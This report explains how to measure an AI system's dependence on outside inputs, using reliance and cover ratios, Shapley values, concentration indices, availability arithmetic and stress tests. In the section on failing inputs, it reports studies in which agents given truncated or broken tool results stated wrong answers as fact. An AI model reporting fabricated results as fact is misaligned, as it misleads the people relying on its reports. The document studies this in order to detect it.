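# Early-warning indicators of fragility in AI systems that depend on external inputs

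## External inputs, fragility and what counts as an early warning

An early-warning indicator of fragility is a measurement that shows, before anything has gone wrong, that an AI system depends too heavily on things its operator does not control. The operator is the organisation that runs the system, such as a bank with a fraud detector or a retailer with a customer assistant. An AI system contains more than a trained model. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, also includes the data sources, the code that prepares the data, the servers, the application that uses the output and the people who act on it. Outside parties own some of these parts and can change them or switch them off.

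An external input is anything a deployed AI system needs at run time that another party controls. A system is fragile if it tends to lose much of its performance when an external input changes, degrades or disappears. Performance means how well the system does what its operator wants, such as the share of frauds it catches or of questions it answers correctly. A system that gets only slightly worse when it loses an input is not fragile in this sense.

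### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a customer asks a freight company's AI assistant whether a container of vaccines will reach Rotterdam by Friday.

The message first reaches servers that the company rents from a cloud provider, and if those servers are down, nothing else happens. The application then sends the text, probably several times, to a hosted model, which is an AI model run by its provider and reached over a network. *AI Assurance* (2026), which sets out a testing strategy for companies, describes a typical chain of five steps: checking the query for safety, working out what the user wants, rewriting the query, drafting an answer from retrieved text, and formatting. If one hosted model does all five, a change in that model affects the answer at five points.

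The assistant needs facts to write a useful draft, so it retrieves documents, including the port's customs rules from a government website and the shipping line's terms from another site. It also calls tools, which are outside functions such as a web search or a vessel-tracking database. (Engineers call a system that chooses and calls tools over several steps an agent.) The tracking database supplies a live data feed with the ship's position. A thermometer inside the container sends readings through its manufacturer's network, and the manufacturer can update the device remotely. Because the cargo is medical, a reviewer employed by a contractor reads the draft before it goes out. The reviewer is also an external input, since they may be sick or off work, and their contract could end.

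The types of external input are cloud services, hosted models, retrieved documents, search and other tools, live data feeds, sensors and human reviewers. Whether an input is external depends on who can change it, not where it sits. If the freight company copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) onto its own machines, the model would stop being an external input, because the company would then decide when it changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a study of how long fairness audits of hosted models stay valid, uses the same criterion.

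### Four ways an input fails

An input can disappear. If the tracking service goes out of business or the port authority blocks automated requests, the assistant's call returns an error.

An external input can be late in two ways. If the reply is slow, a timer expires and the software detects the delay. But a reply can also arrive instantly with old data, such as a ship position from six hours ago, and the timer doesn't detect this.

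An external input can arrive wrong. In an example from the experiments in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported the sum of those rows, 32,000 dollars, as total revenue. The correct total was 48,750 dollars.

An input can also change silently, meaning its content or behaviour changes without an error message or notice. For example, the thermometer's maker might switch its readings from Celsius to Fahrenheit, or a provider might adjust a model without changing its name. Silent change overlaps with arriving wrong, since both can produce a wrong number, but they differ in who might notice. Missing rows are a fault on the supplier's side, so the supplier has a reason to find them. After a silent change, the service may be working as the supplier intends, so the supplier has no reason to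 raise an alarm.

No error message appears because programs that exchange data normally check only delivery and form, such as whether the reply came in time, carries a success code and has the expected fields. An API is the interface through which one program calls another. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses the term "silent API failure" for a response that is well formed and has status 200 (the web's code for success) but contains the wrong number. To catch such a response, the receiving program would need independent information about the right answer, and it usually made the call because it had none. Some of these errors can be caught with arithmetic that must hold whatever the data. The same paper uses the rule that the count of records that meet a condition plus the count of those that do not must equal the total, but nobody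 has an equivalent check for a page of customs rules.

A language model, which reads the content of a reply and not only its form, does somewhat better, but not reliably. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes tools that return text such as "Service under maintenance", which agents often treat as the answer to the question. In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues with four agents, truncated but plausible data led the agents to state a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. When the system denied them permission to read a file, they did so in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%, mostly by reporting that they could not get the data.

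Hosted models make the problem worse because their providers can change them. Facchini distinguishes version drift, in which the model stays the same but the provider changes its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings, from product drift, in which the provider serves a different model under the same name or removes the model altogether. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google recorded the switch in a changelog on its website, but the model's replies did not show it, so an operator who watched only the replies would have had no notice.

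Ordinary randomness also hides changes, because a hosted model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) asked one of Anthropic's models to write database code. Its code passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. They took this as a hint that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure. That may be right, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so a single failure is weak evidence of a change.

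An operator can therefore watch the usual metrics and miss that a system is deteriorating. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, points out that monitoring built to detect outages will show a service as healthy while its decisions get steadily worse.

### What an indicator can measure

An AI system can depend on an outside service in at least four ways, and an indicator that measures one of them may not detect the others.

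The first is reliance, meaning how much performance the system would lose without the input. The operator can measure this directly with an input-removal test, a controlled test that withholds one input and measures the loss. The reliance ratio is the share of the performance lost in one-at-a-time removal tests that is due to external inputs.

Instability covers how often an input fails and how fast its content or behaviour changes. It is a property of the input, not of the system that uses it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) provides some direct evidence for hosted models, reporting 37 suspected changes across 189 hosted-model endpoints (the network addresses at which programs reach a model) in a little over four months.

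Control also matters, meaning who can change the input and what warning they must give. An operator can sometimes regain a little control. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025), a catalogue of bad habits in software that calls language models, recommends naming a fixed, dated version of a model instead of a general alias that the provider moves to newer versions. But the provider can still retire the dated version. Facchini found that the notice periods providers state for generally available models range from none to six months, and found no contract that guarantees a stable model.

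The last is substitutability, meaning how quickly and how well another source can replace the input. Shelby sorts AI components into three classes. A firm can replace a substitutable component with another model or provider in acceptable time. It can do without a degradable one by falling back on something cruder, such as a manual process or a set of fixed rules. An irreducible one has no viable fallback, so the service fails when the component does. Shelby also warns that a documented fallback with no staff or budget does not count as a fallback. The cover ratio is the time a system can run acceptably without an input divided by the time needed to replace that input. A company that has three days of stored data and needs thirty days to switch suppliers has a cover ratio of 0.1, which leaves it exposed for 27 days.

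Reliance on an input and the frequency of its outages should be measured separately, because inputs with the same average loss can pose different risks. Suppose the freight assistant loses its table of port codes for one month in every forty, and its share of correct answers falls by 80 percentage points that month. It also loses its traffic feed every month, which lowers the share by 2 points. Each input accounts for an average loss of 2 points a month, but the table makes the system fragile, while the feed is only a nuisance. An indicator that counts outages would flag the feed and miss the table, while an indicator of reliance would flag the table but not show how close a failure is. The table needs a second source or a stored copy, and the feed may need no remedy.

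The research literature up to November 2026 does not appear to contain a standard ratio that combines these quantities for AI systems, as standard ratios do for banks. Shelby lists a numerical score for substitutability as future work. Naveed and colleagues found nine sources that cite the lack of accepted monitoring standards as a problem, and they count agreement on what to monitor, and how to measure it, among the open problems. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) includes a Dependency Ratio, but it measures people's reliance on AI, dividing the performance of an AI system alone by the performance of a person and the system together. The reliance ratio and the cover ratio are therefore working measures, and neither has an agreed threshold at which a system counts as unsafe.

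### Signals, hits and false alarms

The value of any indicator as a warning depends on when it changes and how often it is right. The terms below come from forecasting and statistics. The examples are invented, except for the dates under "lead time".

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leading signal | Changes before the failure | A provider announces that it will withdraw a model |
| Coincident signal | Changes together with the failure | The share of calls that return errors jumps as a data feed goes down |
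| Lagging signal | Changes only after the failure | Customers complain a week after the answers got worse |
| Hit rate | The share of failures that the indicator flags | Warnings before 8 of 10 outages: 80% |
| False alarm rate | The share of sound systems or quiet periods in which the indicator gives a warning | Warnings in 5 of 50 quiet weeks: 10% |
| Lead time | The interval between a warning and the failure it warns of | Notice on 14 October, shutdown on 14 January: 92 days |
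| AUC | The chance that the indicator ranks a randomly chosen failing case above a randomly chosen sound one; 50% is guessing | Three failing and four sound systems make 12 pairs; the indicator orders 9 correctly: 75% |

Facchini records that in October 2026 OpenAI announced it would shut down gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 the following January. For a system built on that model, the announcement is about as good an early warning as exists, because it is public, dated and unambiguous. But OpenAI's stated policy for such models was six months' notice, so an operator who had planned around the policy would have had half the expected lead time.

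*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a case at the other extreme. In March 2023, developers who used GPT-4 noticed that it followed instructions differently, although no update had been announced. The paper reports that the change came to light through posts on developer forums about 168 hours after it began, and that no monitoring alert fired. A signal that arrives this late can limit the damage but not prevent it.

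Hit rate and false alarm rate only mean something as a pair, because an indicator that always gives a warning has a perfect hit rate. An experiment by Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, shows why. Kraishan broke tools on purpose while six language models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, and recorded whether each model treated the result as a problem. The models did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The second figure looks respectable until one adds that the models also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. (These are coincident signals, since the model reacts to a fault that has already happened, but the arithmetic is the same for leading ones.)

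When failures are rare, most warnings can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. If 10 out of 200 weeks come just before a failure, an indicator with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% gives 8 correct warnings and 19 false ones, so fewer than a third of its warnings are real. Engineers who get that many false alarms tend to stop reading the warnings. AUC measures only whether riskier cases score higher, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold and is useful for comparing indicators. It does not show how many warnings an operator should expect or how early they will come.

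All of these measures also assume that somebody knows when a failure happened, which is often untrue when changes are silent. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, note that the correct answers needed to check a model often arrive late or only in part. They also describe an alert about a sudden drop in page visits from younger users, in the data behind a model that predicts which customers will leave. The cause might be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, which is harmless; a competitor's sale, which means the model needs retraining; or an unannounced change in the data format, which means the data pipeline needs repair. Until someone finds the cause, nobody can score the alert as a hit or a false alarm. Failures that nobody discovers are never counted, so a hit rate measured on a live system is likely to be higher than the true rate.

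Few such measurements exist. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 do not formally evaluate it, and only nine test it on a live system.

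## Theory: how to calculate reliance, concentration and spare time

An invented claims-handling assistant at an insurance company illustrates how to calculate each measure. It reads a claim, looks up repair prices on the web, checks the weather on the day of the damage, compares the claim with the customer's policy and past claims, and proposes a payment. When everything works, it completes 90% of cases correctly.

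The hosted model, the web search service and the weather feed are external inputs. The firm's own records are internal.

### The reliance ratio

Input-removal tests give the firm the following results.

| Input | Control | Correct without it | Loss in points | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | External | 0% | 90 | 52.6% |
| Web search | External | 63% | 27 | 15.8% |
| Weather feed | External | 81% | 9 | 5.3% |
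| Own records | Internal | 45% | 45 | 26.3% |

The losses add up to 171 points, and external inputs account for 126 of them. The reliance ratio is therefore 126/171, or 74%.

Because the ratio is a share, it can mislead unless it is read alongside the losses in points. Suppose the firm redesigned the assistant so that it could do nothing without the firm's own records. The loss from removing those records would rise from 45 to 90 points, and the ratio would fall to 126/216, or 58%, even though the assistant would depend on its suppliers as much as before and have a new way to fail completely. Conversely, a system that loses one point without its only external input, and nothing without any other input, has a ratio of 100% but is in little danger.

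*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines a related measure, fault robustness, which avoids this problem. It is an agent's accuracy when its tools time out or return errors, divided by its normal accuracy and capped at 1. The claims assistant would score 63/90, or 0.7, for the loss of web search and 0 for the loss of the hosted model. An operator who wants to know which supplier matters most has to repeat the test for each input.

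### Overlapping losses and Shapley values

The losses add up to 171 points, more than the 90 the assistant can lose, because they overlap. A case that needs the model, a price from the web and the customer's policy fails when any one of them is missing, so it is counted three times.

Overlap can also hide reliance. If the assistant had two weather feeds that could replace each other, removing either one would cause no loss, so both would appear unimportant. But both might resell observations from the same national weather service, and if that service failed, the assistant would lose the full 9 points. An operator should therefore also remove inputs in groups, especially inputs with a common source.

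Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total performance among the inputs without counting anything twice. If the operator starts with every input off and switches them on one at a time, each input adds some number of points to performance. An input's Shapley value is the average number of points it adds over all possible orders. With four inputs there are 24 orders, and calculating the values requires test results for all 16 combinations of inputs.

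The removal tests above cover only a few of these combinations. Suppose further tests show that the losses multiply. Without web search, the assistant completes 70% of the cases it would otherwise complete. The share is 90% without the weather feed, 50% without the firm's records, and zero without the model. With all four inputs the assistant completes 90% of cases, so the model alone completes 90% × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 28.35%. If the inputs are added in the order model, search, records, weather, they contribute 28.35, 12.15, 40.5 and 9 points. If the order is records, search, model, weather, the records and search add nothing, because no case can succeed without a model, and the model then adds 81 points. The averages over all 24 orders are as follows.

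| Input | Shapley value in points | Share of the 90 points |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 56.1 | 62.3% |
| Web search | 10.9 | 12.1% |
| Weather feed | 3.4 | 3.8% |
| Own records | 19.6 | 21.8% |

The external inputs now account for 78%, slightly more than the 74% from the removal tests.

*AgentSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to the tools of an AI agent, describes them as the only fair way to divide the credit. Inputs that contribute equally get equal values, an input that contributes nothing gets zero, and the values add up to the total. Shapley values are better suited to comparing inputs, or to tracking whether external inputs account for a growing part of the system's performance, than to preparing for a failure. The model's Shapley value is 56 points, but losing the model would lower performance by 90.

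Shapley values require many tests to calculate, because each additional input doubles the number of combinations. Ten inputs would need 1,024 tests, each with enough cases to give a reliable percentage. *AgentSHAP* reduces the number of tests by using a random sample of combinations. It scores each combination by how similar the agent's response is to its response with all tools, so it measures how much a tool changes the response, not necessarily how much the tool improves it. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies Shapley values to an agent's internal modules, such as planning and reflection, using more than 1,500 test entries.

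Whether the extra tests are worth running depends on how strongly the components interact. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of an AI agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (the agent's review of its own work). With a small language model and questions that require facts from several documents, Liu found that tool use accounted for 70% of the sum of the absolute Shapley values. For a set of mathematics problems, the published values give tool use a share of 55%. Reliance therefore depends on the task, and an operator should measure it on the mix of cases the system handles in practice.

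Liu also found that some components did harm. On the mathematics problems, removing planning from the full agent raised its accuracy from 24% to 42%. A removal test would record this as a negative loss, which the reliance ratio cannot sensibly include. The operator can leave such a component out of the ratio and should probably also remove it from the system.

Interactions between components were real but fairly small. Over ten runs of the document questions, adding reflection to tool use lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.193, while adding it to tool use with structured reasoning left the score almost unchanged, at 0.220 against 0.215. Still, a formula that gave each component a fixed effect, regardless of the others, explained 92% of the variation between combinations. This suggests that testing one input at a time is good enough to find the inputs that matter most. The evidence is indirect,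 because Liu studied parts of the agent's own software rather than outside suppliers, and mostly used small models.

### Concentration

The Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares, measures how concentrated the reliance is. Economists use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. For the claims assistant, the shares from the removal tests give 0.526² + 0.158² + 0.053² + 0.263², or 0.37. Dividing 1 by the index gives 2.7, the effective number of inputs. The assistant has four inputs, but its reliance is as concentrated as if it had 2.7 equally important ones.

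If one supplier provides both the model and the web search, its combined share is 68.4%, the index rises to 0.54, and the effective number of suppliers falls to 1.9. These figures count the firm as the supplier of its own records. If the index covers only outside suppliers, it is 0.87 and the effective number is 1.2.

Grouping by supplier is usually more useful, because a contract dispute or bankruptcy affects everything a company provides. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes that authorities count the critical AI services that depend on a single provider or on closely connected providers. It also notes that some large technology companies now offer both AI models and the computing infrastructure that runs them. An operator may therefore have fewer independent suppliers than contracts.

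The result depends on how losses are counted. Adding the shares of the model and the search service counts some losses twice, since withdrawing both at once would cause a loss of 90 points, not 117. Using 90 points for the joint supplier gives an index of 0.49 and an effective number of 2.0. To see whether concentration is rising, an operator has to use the same method every year.

A system with a low index can still be fragile, so the index is informative only alongside the individual losses. Spreading an investment portfolio evenly limits the damage that any one company can do, but the inputs to an AI system often work as a chain, and each may be indispensable. For example, a system with four inputs might fail completely, losing all 90 points, if any one of them fails. The inputs would then have equal shares, giving an index of 0.25 and four effective inputs, and the system would look better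 diversified than the claims assistant.

### Availability of the whole chain

Reliance describes what an outage would cost. How often some input will be missing depends on the inputs' availability, which is the share of time that each one works. Suppose that the hosted model is available 99.5% of the time, web search 99.0%, the weather feed 99.5% and the firm's records 99.95%. If outages are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all four work at a given moment is the product:

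0.995 × 0.990 × 0.995 × 0.9995 = 0.9796

At least one input is therefore missing 2.04% of the time, or about 15 hours in a 730-hour month, even though no single supplier is down for more than 7.3 hours.

Most of those hours do limited damage. Web search failures cause about half of them, and the assistant still completes 63% of cases without web search. If the losses compound as before, the average share of cases completed correctly falls only from 90% to 89.2%. But the average doesn't show that the model is down for a few hours each month, when the assistant can't process any claims.

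Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently. When the components in a chain have high availability, the resulting error is modest and on the cautious side. The assistant would lack at least one input for between 7.3 hours a month, if all the shorter outages fell within those of the search service, and 15.0 hours, if no outages overlapped.

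The same reasoning gives almost no information at lower reliabilities. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that if all we know is that four components each succeed 75% of the time, it is still possible that all four never succeed together. This matters for AI agents, which fail much more often than servers do. Availability figures also leave out silent changes.

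### Backups and shared failures

Assuming that a backup supplier fails independently of the main one makes the system look safer than it is. Suppose the firm signs up a second search service to take over when the first is down, and each is down 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down at once 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, of the time. This is about four minutes a month, compared with 7.3 hours for one service alone.

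But both services might rent servers in the same data centre or depend on the same network. Engineers allow for such common causes with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from events affecting the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the measure to Fleming and calls it the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems. If each supplier is down a share q of the time and the beta factor is β, then approximately

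share of time both are down = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 1% and β at 0.1, the common outages take up 0.1% of the time. The separate outages, at 0.9% for each supplier, coincide 0.0081% of the time. Both services are therefore down about 0.11% of the time, or 47 minutes a month, roughly eleven times the figure for independent outages. (The beta factor strictly refers to failure rates, so this calculation assumes that common and separate outages last equally long.)

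Adding a third supplier with the same weakness would reduce downtime by less than four minutes a month, because the shared outages would remain. Moving one of the two existing services to a different data centre could reduce it much more.

The mechanism that switches between suppliers can fail too. If it fails one time in twenty when the firm needs it, the assistant has no search about 0.15% of the time. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about systems that take a majority vote among several models, where adding models cannot reduce the failure rate below that of the voting step.

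One test used a majority vote among three models that read official web pages about chemicals and listed the hazard warnings. On substances with two or more warnings, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the middle one failed in 7 of 69, and the weakest failed in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once in 70. Voting protected against the weakest model but was no better than using the best one alone. The whole test covered only nine substances, but it shows why a backup needs its own performance test.

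Bhardwaj and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how large the shared part is for AI models. In their main experiment, one AI agent handed work to another across 18,000 tasks. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which at least one failed. Giving the second agent a different model significantly weakened the link between their failures. Using a model from another vendor did not significantly weaken it further.

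A second copy of the same model is therefore a poor check on the first. The experiment measured wrong results, not outages, so a different vendor may still be useful protection against a data centre failure or a withdrawn service. The 90% figure also depends on how often each agent fails, as Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge. If one agent fails on 10% of tasks and another on 50%, the overlap can't exceed 20%, even if the first never fails alone, so such percentages are unreliable for comparing pairs of agents with different failure rates.

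Using different models also offers little protection if they all read the same faulty source. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three AI reviewers who approve an action when two of them agree. When the reviewers shared a faulty source, they approved unsafe actions in 97.3% of runs, or 96.8% if they used different models. When they got their evidence by separate routes, the rate fell to 6.72%. This result follows largely from how the simulation was programmed, so it illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't show how often real sources fail this way. Disagreement among the reviewers also rose from 25.8% to 90.8% when their evidence came by separate routes, so an operator with separate sources could treat a jump in disagreement as a sign that one source has gone wrong.

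### The cover ratio

Suppose the firm's stored copies of recent search results keep the assistant running acceptably for 12 hours after the search service disappears. Replacing the service takes 72 hours, because the firm has to sign a contract, connect the new service and test the assistant with it. The cover ratio (running time without the input divided by replacement time) is 12/72, or 0.17. A ratio below 1 means there will be a gap in acceptable service, which here lasts 60 hours.

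Those 72 hours must include testing. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of a system's reliability expires when its model, documents or tools change, so results with the old search service don't show that the assistant works with the new one.

The length of the gap matters as much as the ratio. An input with 10 minutes of cover and a replacement time of one hour also has a ratio of 0.17, but its gap is only 50 minutes. The number of correct cases lost also depends on reliance. If the firm handles 100 claims an hour, a 60-hour gap at a loss of 27 points means about 1,620 fewer correct cases. The same gap in the weather feed would mean 540 fewer.

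Advance notice raises the ratio. If the search provider announced its closure 92 days ahead, the firm would have 2,208 hours of normal service plus 12 hours of stored results, and the ratio would be about 31. An operator should therefore calculate the ratio separately for sudden failures and announced withdrawals. For withdrawals, it should use the notice period in the contract, if there is one, because a supplier can shorten notice it gives voluntarily.

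The ratio also assumes that the operator knows the input has failed. After a silent change, the assistant keeps using the faulty results and may store them, so the stored copy offers no protection. Replacement can also take longer than planned if a large supplier fails and many customers look for an alternative in the same week. Banks' liquidity ratios, which compare liquid assets with the outflows expected in a crisis, have a similar problem.

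### Testing whether harm accelerates

Removal tests show what happens when an input disappears, but many inputs first arrive late or incomplete. A test by Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund, shows whether the harm grows faster than the disturbance. It compares the results of three shocks of different sizes, spaced equally:

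H = (harm at the smaller shock + harm at the larger shock) / 2 − harm at the middle shock

Suppose that during a storm the weather feed runs late, and the assistant gets 1% of storm claims wrong at a delay of 10 minutes, 2% at 20 minutes and 9% at 30 minutes. H is (1 + 9)/2 − 2, or +3 percentage points. Going from 10 to 20 minutes adds one point of errors, and going from 20 to 30 adds seven, so the harm accelerates. If the errors were 1%, 2% and 3%, H would be zero. (For quantities such as profit, where a larger number is better, the sign is reversed and a negative H indicates fragility.)

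H also measures how much variability in the delay raises the error rate. A feed that is always 20 minutes late causes a 2% error rate. A feed that is 10 minutes late half the time and 30 minutes late the other half has the same average delay but causes a 5% error rate, so H is 3 percentage points. An operator who monitors only the average delay would not see any change.

Testing at only one delay can rank inputs wrongly. If another feed causes errors of 4%, 6% and 8% at the same delays, it looks three times as harmful as the weather feed at 20 minutes but is less harmful at 30 minutes.

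Taleb and colleagues found this kind of reversal when they applied the test to 12 large US banks. They measured how far a simulated recession would reduce each bank's capital ratio, its cushion against losses. One bank lost 15.07 percentage points, the second-largest fall, but a slightly worse or milder recession would have changed that result by only 0.24 points either way. The most fragile bank by this test lost 8.48 points, the seventh-largest fall. A slightly worse recession would have increased its loss by 1.86 points, while a slightly milder one would have reduced it by only 1.28.

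The method can work even with an inaccurate model. Taleb and colleagues compare it to measuring a child with a faulty tape measure, which gives the wrong height but still shows whether the child is growing. For an AI system, a rough simulation of delays may therefore be enough to find accelerating harm, even if the simulated error rates are wrong. But the simulation's errors must be reasonably consistent across the three shocks.

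The test gives a ranking, not a probability of failure, and it detects only what happens within the chosen range. If the weather feed became useless after 45 minutes, tests at 10, 20 and 30 minutes could miss it. Taleb and colleagues recommend repeating the test with other shocks but acknowledge that there is no clear rule for when to stop. Their bank results are illustrations from a stress-test model. They did not check whether banks with worse scores later failed more often, so the paper gives no hit rate or false alarm rate.

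### Critical slowing down

All the measures so far require a deliberate test or an inventory of inputs. Another approach is to look for warnings in the ordinary fluctuations of a running system. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues reviewed evidence that many systems, from lakes to the climate, recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold beyond which they change abruptly. This is called critical slowing down.

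The claims assistant's backlog can show how it works. Let x(t) be the number of waiting claims above the normal level in hour t. Each hour, part of the excess remains and random events add to it or reduce it:

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise

The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the excess that remains after an hour. If the assistant has plenty of spare capacity, φ is low and a backlog clears quickly. As the hosted model becomes overloaded and its replies slow down, φ rises towards 1.

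The variance, which measures how widely the backlog fluctuates, follows from this equation. Multiplying x by φ multiplies its variance by φ², and the noise adds its own variance, σ². If the backlog's variance V is stable from hour to hour, then V = φ²V + σ², which gives

V = σ² / (1 − φ²)

| Share of the excess left after an hour (φ) | Hours until half the excess clears | Variance, as a multiple of σ² |
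|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

An operator could therefore look for slower recovery, wider fluctuations, or a stronger correlation between the backlog in one hour and the next, which in this model equals φ. Variance alone is ambiguous because larger bursts of claims raise σ², and with it the variance, even if the assistant clears its backlog as quickly as before. Scheffer and colleagues list such changes in outside disturbances as one cause of misleading signals, and note that detecting a rise in correlation may require long records.

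One study cited as evidence from real systems found that a significant rise in correlation preceded each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) object to this kind of evidence because it starts from cases already known to have ended in collapse.

Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population under constant conditions, so that nothing was pushing it towards a threshold. Some populations died out by chance, and they examined the period just before 266 of these collapses. Variance and correlation still tended to rise more than in the simulations as a whole, because a population can only die out by chance through a run of bad steps in the same direction, which looks like slower recovery and wider fluctuations. In a follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013),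 they found that large chance deviations raise the variance whether or not a collapse follows.

An operator who collects the logs from before ten outages and finds rising variance in eight of them is in the same position. The hit rate looks like 80%, but without logs from quiet periods the false alarm rate is unknown. Boettiger and Hastings point out that repeated experiments avoid this error because they include cases where nothing collapsed. They also fitted a mathematical model of an approaching threshold to the 266 collapses, and it gave no false detections. The model assumes a particular kind of threshold, and they caution that the method isn't immune to the same bias.

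Even a perfect method based on critical slowing down would miss many failures of external inputs. Critical slowing down occurs when a system moves gradually towards a threshold, and Scheffer and colleagues state that it gives no warning of a shift caused by a fast and permanent change in outside conditions. If a search provider decides on Monday to close its service on Tuesday, the assistant's backlog will fluctuate as usual on Monday, because the decision does not depend on how well the assistant is running. An overloaded service that slows over several weeks might produce the signal, but for a sudden withdrawal the operator has to rely on notices, contract terms and a cover ratio calculated in advance.

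## Controlled experiments: removing, delaying and corrupting inputs

In a controlled experiment, the operator deliberately causes a failure to learn how much the system depends on an input before losing it. The insurance firm could switch off the weather feed in a copy of its claims assistant that no customer uses, run old claims through it and count the mistakes, rather than wait for the feed to fail during a storm. Power-grid engineers and weather forecasters have run such experiments for decades, and much of the method comes from them.

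### The N-1 rule

Under the N-1 rule, a power grid with N components, such as power lines, transformers and generators, must keep supplying its customers after losing any one of them. Planners simulate each loss in turn. If losing one line would overload its neighbours, they redirect the power or build more capacity before the line fails. After a real loss, operators rearrange the network so that it could survive another.

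To apply the rule to an AI system, the operator must define survival. Suppose the insurance firm can cope if the claims assistant completes at least 60% of cases correctly, because staff check its proposals and can handle the rest. The assistant completes 63% correctly without web search and 81% without the weather feed, so it survives the loss of either one. It completes 45% without the firm's own records and none without the hosted model, so it fails the N-1 test for both of those inputs.

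A spare copy of the records and an equally good second model would fix both failures. The assistant would then pass N-1, but it would complete only 56.7% of cases (90% × 0.7 × 0.9) if web search and the weather feed failed together.

The rule requires no estimate of how often anything fails, which is useful when nobody has one. But it treats a monthly loss the same as one that happens once every fifty years. It also depends on a correct list of components, in which two feeds with a common source count as one.

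### Data-denial experiments

Weather centres calculate forecasts from observations by satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations. In a data-denial experiment, they rerun the forecasts for a past period without one class of observation, then compare these and the full-data forecasts with the weather that followed. Everything else stays the same, so any difference between the two sets of forecasts comes from the missing observations.

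In the spring of 2020, airlines cancelled most of their flights and the number of weather reports from aircraft fell sharply. Forecasters had simulated this kind of loss, but a real one is harder to interpret than a rerun because the weather also changes, and some weeks are easier to forecast than others.

The insurance firm can rerun last year's claims in the same way, since it knows how they ended. It needs a record of what each input supplied at the time, because a web page on repair prices may have changed since. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes software that keeps such a record for AI agents. The software stores every tool response from a normal run, then reruns the agent with one response altered. The agent receives the stored responses as long as it makes the same calls as before. Once it does something different, no stored response fits, and its calls go to the real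 tools. From then on, the inputs to the two runs differ by more than the altered response, a problem weather forecasters don't have.

A denial test can also overstate the lasting effect of losing an input. A fraud detector trained on customers' locations may do badly on the day the location feed stops, but retraining it without locations might recover much of the lost performance, because other data carry some of the same information. The drop in performance before retraining measures the system's fragility, while the drop that remains afterwards measures how far other data can replace the feed.

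### A stress test, step by step

The test starts with a fixed set of tasks with known answers, such as 200 settled claims in the same mix as the firm's daily work. The firm runs the assistant on them with all its inputs at least twice before removing any. A language model's answers vary from run to run, and without a second run the firm would blame that variation on whichever input it removes next.

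Results can vary widely between runs even without a fault. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, with a range from 41.7% for the least consistent models to 84.4% for the most consistent one. When a tool timed out once during the task, the run ended in the same state as a fault-free run 59.6% of the time. That is less than four percentage points lower, a difference that could be chance. Without the fault-free comparison, the timeout would seem to change the outcome of about 40% of the tasks.

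The number of tasks limits how small a loss the test can detect. With 200 claims and 90% correct, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. For the difference between two independent runs, it is 3.0 points, so a loss of less than about 6 points could be luck. Comparing the runs claim by claim is more sensitive. Suppose removing the weather feed makes 12 claims fail that had succeeded and 4 succeed that had failed, a net loss of 4 points. If the feed made no difference, each of the 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. The firm should test more claims before deciding the feed matters.

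The firm next removes each input in turn, as it did for the reliance ratio, and then removes pairs. Ten inputs make 45 pairs, so a firm with many inputs can start with pairs that share a supplier or could replace each other. It should also imitate the way an input is likely to fail, because an error message, an empty reply and a connection that hangs can have different effects.

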